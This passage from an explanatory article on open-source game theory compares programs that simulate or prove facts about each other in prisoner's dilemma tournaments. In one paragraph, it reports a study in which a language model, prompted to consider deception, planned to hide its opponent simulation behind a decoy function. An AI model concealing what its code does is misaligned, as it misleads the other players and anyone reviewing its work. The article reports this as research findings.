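The entries also differed in what they did after a timeout. The third-placed program, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, defected if a simulation didn't finish. TwoFacedTit cooperated if its simulation took more than ten milliseconds. We can't tell from the results which response was better, because the programs differed in many other ways. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times, but most programs were deterministic, and 963 runs ended with the same three programs in the final. Timing may also have affected the results. In the comments on *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*,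 a contestant reported race conditions, where the outcome depends on which of several processes finishes first, and said a proposed fix would not remove them all.

The first Manifold tournament received 62 submissions, 42 of them valid, and its matches had random lengths. Multicore's winning program simulated its opponent's next move and the opponent's response to two defections in a row. The program played tit for tat if the opponent would cooperate and then punish both defections, and defected otherwise. In every simulation the opponent faced tit for tat instead of Multicore's program, so an opponent that also simulated couldn't start an endless loop.

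This is a single-level test like that of F_1, so an opponent could recognise tit for tat's text and behave well only towards that. The trick would achieve less than in a one-shot game, because a program that plays tit for tat in the real match responds to defection by defecting in the next round. Multicore scored 85 points, one more than each program would have received if all had always cooperated. Tit for tat scored 66, DefectBot 57 and CooperateBot 42. Multicore later found that some points had come from entries that cooperated only with particular opponents, but removing those points would not have changed the order of the top five.

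For the sequel, the organiser ran programs and simulations in separate processes, which isolated them better but slowed everything down. Multicore estimated on Manifold's discussion page that the new code was at least a hundred times slower. A contestant found that calls to the supplied simulation function regularly timed out, even when given 200 milliseconds to run a simple opponent. Each program had only one second in total, so the contestant concluded that simulation was an unreliable strategy.

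### What to do when time runs out

A program that limits its simulations needs a default action for timeouts. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent against itself for up to one second. It copies the result if there is one and defects otherwise.

BudgetBot defects against some programs that would have cooperated with it. When it faces an ε-grounded FairBot, the two simulate each other until the ε-grounded FairBot grounds, because BudgetBot never does. Each simulated BudgetBot has its own timer, but the outermost timer started first and so runs out first. If the ε-grounded FairBot has time for n random draws, BudgetBot defects with probability (1−ε)^n:

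| ε | Time for 10 draws | Time for 100 draws | Time for 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically never |

In the real game, the ε-grounded FairBot runs its own simulation of BudgetBot, which can time out too. With ε at 0.01 and time for 100 draws, each player earns about 2.3 instead of 3.

According to *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, BudgetBot times out against the ε-grounded FairBot as readily as against a program that inspects code. The table suggests this is true only if ε is very small or the programs run slowly. A larger ε makes a timeout less likely, but doesn't help if the opponent is slow for another reason. When two BudgetBots play each other, nothing ends the chain of simulations, so both run out of time and defect, as two copies of Howard's step-limited program do.

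If BudgetBot cooperated after a timeout, it would always cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, which would cooperate in return. But another player could then earn 4 by submitting a program that waited two seconds and defected.

As a compromise, BudgetBot can cooperate with probability g after a timeout. A slow defector then earns 1 + 3g on average, which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if g is at most 2/3. The table also shows the payoffs against a slow copier, an ε-grounded FairBot whose ε is so small that BudgetBot almost always times out.

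| Probability of cooperating after a timeout | BudgetBot and a slow copier each earn | A slow defector earns | BudgetBot earns against a slow defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 2.33 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

If a player expects only these two kinds of slow opponent, a higher probability is better when more than a third of them are copiers. But a probability above 2/3 gives other players a reason to submit slow defectors. A player who can choose ε does better by making it large enough that chains of simulations almost always end in time, and defecting after a timeout.

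### A price on every step

Fortnow reduces a player's payoff for each step their program takes. At the suggested rate, each step multiplies the payoff by about 1 − 10^(−12), so a player whose program takes a trillion steps keeps about 37% of their payoff. A player like Quinn would lose part of their own payoff by making opponents wait.

The penalty for running time also means that two ε-grounded FairBots are no longer an equilibrium, although a player gains very little by switching to CooperateBot. With ε at 0.01 and a million steps for each of the 99 simulations in an average chain, a player loses about 0.0003 of their payoff of 3. CooperateBot is an equally good reply without the penalty, and slightly better with it because it takes almost no time to run. Fortnow's programs must be deterministic, but players may choose among them at random, and the same argument applies to copiers with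 randomly drawn depths.

Fortnow's own equilibrium avoids this by comparing texts, as the exact-copy program does. A program that finds a mismatch simulates the other program and plays whatever hurts the opponent most. A player who leaves out the comparison to save time changes the text and so triggers the punishment.

Simulation is only a threat here, and deviators can't escape it by stalling. The punishing program runs the deviator's program on the same input it receives in the real game. If the deviator's program halts, so does the punisher's simulation. If the deviator's program simulates the punisher, neither halts and both players get zero.

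The same threat works in a game where each player names an integer. The higher number wins $100, and a tie splits the money. The game has no ordinary equilibrium because a player can always gain by choosing a larger number. Fortnow's programs output 1 if their texts match. Otherwise, a program runs its opponent and outputs the opponent's number plus one. Each player gets almost $50, and a deviator gets nothing. Charging for time isn't enough to produce these payoffs. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) also charges for time, but its players don't read each other's code. In every equilibrium of the kind it studies, both players' payoffs in this game approach zero in the limit.

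### Programs written by language models

Language models can write programs for such games, but these programs have made little use of simulation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write Python programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid. Each program received its opponent's code as text and could analyse it. The models could rewrite their programs between matches after seeing the opponent's previous code.

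In one coin game, the researchers told the model to maximise its score and to consider deceiving its opponent. The model copied the simple, predictable rule from its opponent's previous program into its own. For each possible move, the new program used this rule to work out the opponent's reply and the resulting scores, then chose the move that gave it the greatest advantage.

The program couldn't loop endlessly, because the copied rule didn't simulate anything and the program never ran the opponent's current code. But its predictions could be wrong if the opponent had changed its program since the last match. The model had also planned to hide the simulation from the other player behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, but it left the decoy out of the final program.

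## Meeting programs that prove instead of simulate

A program can also predict its opponent by searching for a proof of what the opponent will do. Such a program never runs the opponent, so it needs neither a depth limit nor a grounding probability. Players who write their programs independently may choose different methods, so it matters whether a program that simulates can cooperate with one that proves.

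The simplest such program is the FairBot of Barasz and colleagues, called the proof-based FairBot here to distinguish it from the ε-grounded one. It cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Every program has a numerical code, so statements about what a program does can be written as statements about numbers.

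If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, the proof-based FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can earn more than 3.

### Why two proof searches both succeed

If both players submit this program, each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Both programs do cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. One might expect both searches to fail, because the setup looks like the copiers' endless loop. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument.

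The proof uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem. For any statement P, if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. In this proof, P is the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. Suppose P is provable. Each program then finds a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Both programs therefore cooperate, so P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
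4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P, so both searches succeed.

The theorem depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) outline the argument for this case in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then both programs cooperate". If S has a proof, Peano arithmetic can verify that proof, so it also proves that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and the programs find that proof and cooperate. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate, which is S itself. The argument therefore proves S, and it follows that both programs cooperate.

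The default action determines whether two identical copiers cooperate. The proof-based FairBot defects by default, but two copies of it cooperate because each can prove that the other will, so neither uses its default. The outcome depends on the statement they try to prove. Critch and colleagues also describe the reverse program, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its cooperative default makes it look friendlier than FairBot.

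When a proof-based FairBot meets the reverse program, the FairBot defects and the other cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for versions with the same limit on proof length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and each proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must act differently. The FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Each program plays its own default, just as F_k and X_k do.

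### Limiting the length of proofs

No procedure can determine in general whether a statement is provable, so the proof-based FairBot as described can't run. Critch (2019) solves this by having the program search only proofs of up to k characters and defect if it finds none. Two such programs cooperate if both limits are above some threshold, even if their limits and coding styles differ. If the limits are too low for any useful proof, both defect.

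Two copies of Howard's step-limited program always run out of steps, but a proof about a search can be much shorter than the search. One proof shows that the programs cooperate for every k above the threshold. To apply it to a particular k, a program only has to add a few lines containing that number. Even a very large number takes few characters to write, so the whole proof fits within the limit.

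Knowing k also doesn't help an opponent exploit the FairBot, though it does help against the depth-limited copier F_k. An opponent can make its cooperation too hard to prove, but this only makes the FairBot defect.

Critch relied on assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can check its own proofs. For one specific proof system, Duclaux and colleagues proved what Critch's argument needs and checked the result with the proof assistant Lean.

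### Cooperation between the two methods

Oesterheld shows that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with three kinds of proof-based program. The easiest case is CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), which Critch and colleagues introduced. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that implication, and defects otherwise.

The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies CIMCIC, so it cooperates if CIMCIC does. This is easy to prove from the code, so CIMCIC finds the proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too. The proof can handle the randomness by splitting the random strings into two cases. If ε is 1/128, for example, one case covers strings that begin with seven zeros and the other covers the rest.

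The proof-based FairBot has a harder task, because it must prove that its opponent cooperates without first assuming that it will cooperate itself. Let P be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. If P is provable, the proof-based FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. Oesterheld explains that this works because playing against an ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself.

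Neither argument depends on the size of ε, but the programs are an equilibrium only if ε is at most 2/3. The ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent at most once, and the opponent searches for a proof instead of running anything. This prevents a long chain of simulations, so a small ε adds almost no running time against these programs.

### PrudentBot and its test

The proof-based FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and so misses the chance to earn 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

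- Its opponent cooperates with it.
- Its opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with copies of itself and with the proof-based FairBot.

The second proof needs a stronger set of axioms. To show that a proof-based FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that the FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an extra axiom for this test.

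The ε-grounded FairBot fails PrudentBot's original test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded FairBot does so with probability 1−ε, so it passes if θ is at most 1−ε. The argument for cooperation is then the same as for the proof-based FairBot. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only when it grounds.

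The exact-copy program also fails to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, or with any of the proof-based programs. With ε at 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Opponent | Opponent earns | ε-grounded FairBot earns |
|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC | 3 | 3 |
| Proof-based FairBot | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot, θ = 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot, θ = 0.95 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Exact-copy program | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, but they matter for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues study a version that must find both proofs within k characters. To cooperate with a copy, it needs a short proof that the copy's search fails against DefectBot. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the limit, or therefore whether two copies cooperate. The same question is open when this version meets a proof-based FairBot with the same limit.

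This problem shouldn't arise with the ε-grounded FairBot. It runs DefectBot and copies the result, so a proof that it usually defects doesn't have to show that a search fails.

### What each method costs

The simplest way to search for proofs is to try every string of characters. If there are 100 possible characters, increasing the maximum length by one makes the search about 100 times as long. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth, but point out that their results don't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But choosing the right proof in advance gets harder as the programs' code is allowed to vary more. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two proof-based FairBots could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave building them as an open problem.

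Proof search also requires code that the program can analyse. If a program always cooperates but its code is too tangled for a short proof of this, a proof-based FairBot defects against it. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it rewards players for making their cooperation easy to verify. An ε-grounded FairBot only needs to run the tangled program and see that it cooperates. Filan noted that simulation might be especially useful for neural networks, which are hard to prove things about.

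Simulation takes a lot of computation when the opponent also simulates and ε is small. Oesterheld suggests a compiler that combines the two methods by recognising the recursion and drawing the length of the chain at random instead of running it. The compiler can draw the number of simulations, n, by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and rounding ln(u)/ln(1−ε) down to a whole number. If ε is 0.01 and u is 0.5, n is 68.

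The compiler then computes what a chain of that length would return. For two copies of the earlier program that contributes one unit more than its simulated opponent, a draw of 68 gives the full contribution of 10 without running any simulations. Each contribution is as likely as before, so the shortcut doesn't affect the players' incentives.

Filan pointed out that a compiler like this does prove something about the programs. Oesterheld agreed, but said it would look only for particular patterns. The extra code also makes a program more complicated, and Filan noted in another context that more complicated programs are harder for others to prove things about.

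### Testing against DefectBot by simulation

To exploit CooperateBot, a program needs something like PrudentBot's second test. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program must cooperate with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with the proof-based FairBot and relies only on what it can prove about how its opponent plays against it. It can prove that both opponents cooperate, so it has no basis for treating them differently. The ε-grounded FairBot has the same problem, since its simulations of CooperateBot and of another ε-grounded FairBot both end in cooperation.

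Adding the test to a simulator causes trouble because a simulation gives only a sample of the opponent's behaviour. Suppose a program still cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise first runs its opponent against DefectBot. If the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, the program defects. If not, the program simulates how the opponent plays against it and copies that move.

When two copies meet, each test has probability ε of giving a false alarm, because the simulated copy may ground and cooperate with DefectBot. A false alarm makes the program defect, and the programs above it in the chain usually copy this. Let x be the probability that each program defects against its copy. Then

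x = (1−ε)(ε + (1−ε)x), which gives x = (1−ε)/(2−ε).

With ε at 0.01, the programs defect 49.7% of the time and each player earns about 2 instead of 3. Lowering ε doesn't help, because it makes false alarms rarer but the chain of simulations longer. Running the test twice and defecting only if the opponent cooperates both times reduces the defection rate to about 1%, but requires another simulation. PrudentBot avoids false alarms because it can prove the exact probability.

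DefectBot may also be the wrong program to test against. An opponent could recognise DefectBot's text and defect against it, but cooperate with everything else. This opponent would pass the test, even though a player could safely exploit it by submitting any other program that defects.

The player mainly wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player's own program defected. A proof-based program can express this as an "if" statement, though proving it may be difficult. But a simulator has to run the opponent against an actual program, and Filan saw no good way to specify "a version of me that defects". Oesterheld replied that the question would be clearer if programs could run each other but not read each other's code. A program could then replace every call its opponent makes to it with a fixed action.

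### Editing the simulations out of the opponent's code

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries a similar replacement on programs whose code is visible. After NiceProbeSimulator fails, the post proposes NiceProbeInspector, which works in three steps:

1. It copies its opponent's code and finds the places where the opponent simulates it.
2. It replaces each of these simulations with the result "cooperate".
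3. It analyses the edited code and cooperates if that code can never defect.

The edited ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whether or not it grounds, so NiceProbeInspector cooperates without running anything. Analyzing the edited code is easier than an ordinary proof about the opponent because the edited code no longer refers back to NiceProbeInspector.

In step 2, NiceProbeInspector must replace only simulations of its play against its current opponent. Suppose an opponent cooperates only if NiceProbeInspector would cooperate with DefectBot. If step 2 replaced that simulation too, the edited code would always cooperate. But NiceProbeInspector actually defects against DefectBot, so the opponent would defect in the real game and earn 4. The rules must also stop programs from disguising the simulations it should replace, for example by running NiceProbeInspector under another name.

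Two copies of NiceProbeInspector still defect against each other. Neither simulates its opponent, so there is no simulation to replace, and each must analyse a program that is analysing it. Replacing the result of the opponent's analysis with "cooperate" as well would let some opponents fool NiceProbeInspector. An opponent could rewrite NiceProbeInspector's code so that it always defects, analyse that version instead, and defect because of what it finds. If NiceProbeInspector replaced that result too, it would wrongly conclude that the opponent cooperates. Proof-based FairBots handle the circularity of mutual analysis with Löb's theorem, which NiceProbeInspector doesn't use.

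The second problem is that an opponent that would cooperate with a cooperative program may fail to recognise one. BudgetBot, for example, defects if its simulation takes more than a second. The edit removes the slow simulation, so NiceProbeInspector predicts that BudgetBot will cooperate, and does the same. In the real game, BudgetBot may run out of time simulating NiceProbeInspector and defect, leaving NiceProbeInspector's player with 0.

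CIMCIC avoids this loss because its proof must cover everything BudgetBot does, including what happens when time runs out. If BudgetBot can't simulate CIMCIC within a second, it defects whatever CIMCIC would do. If CIMCIC found a proof that its cooperation implies BudgetBot's, it would cooperate while BudgetBot defected, and the proved statement would be false. No such proof can exist if the axioms prove only true statements, so CIMCIC defects and both players earn 1.
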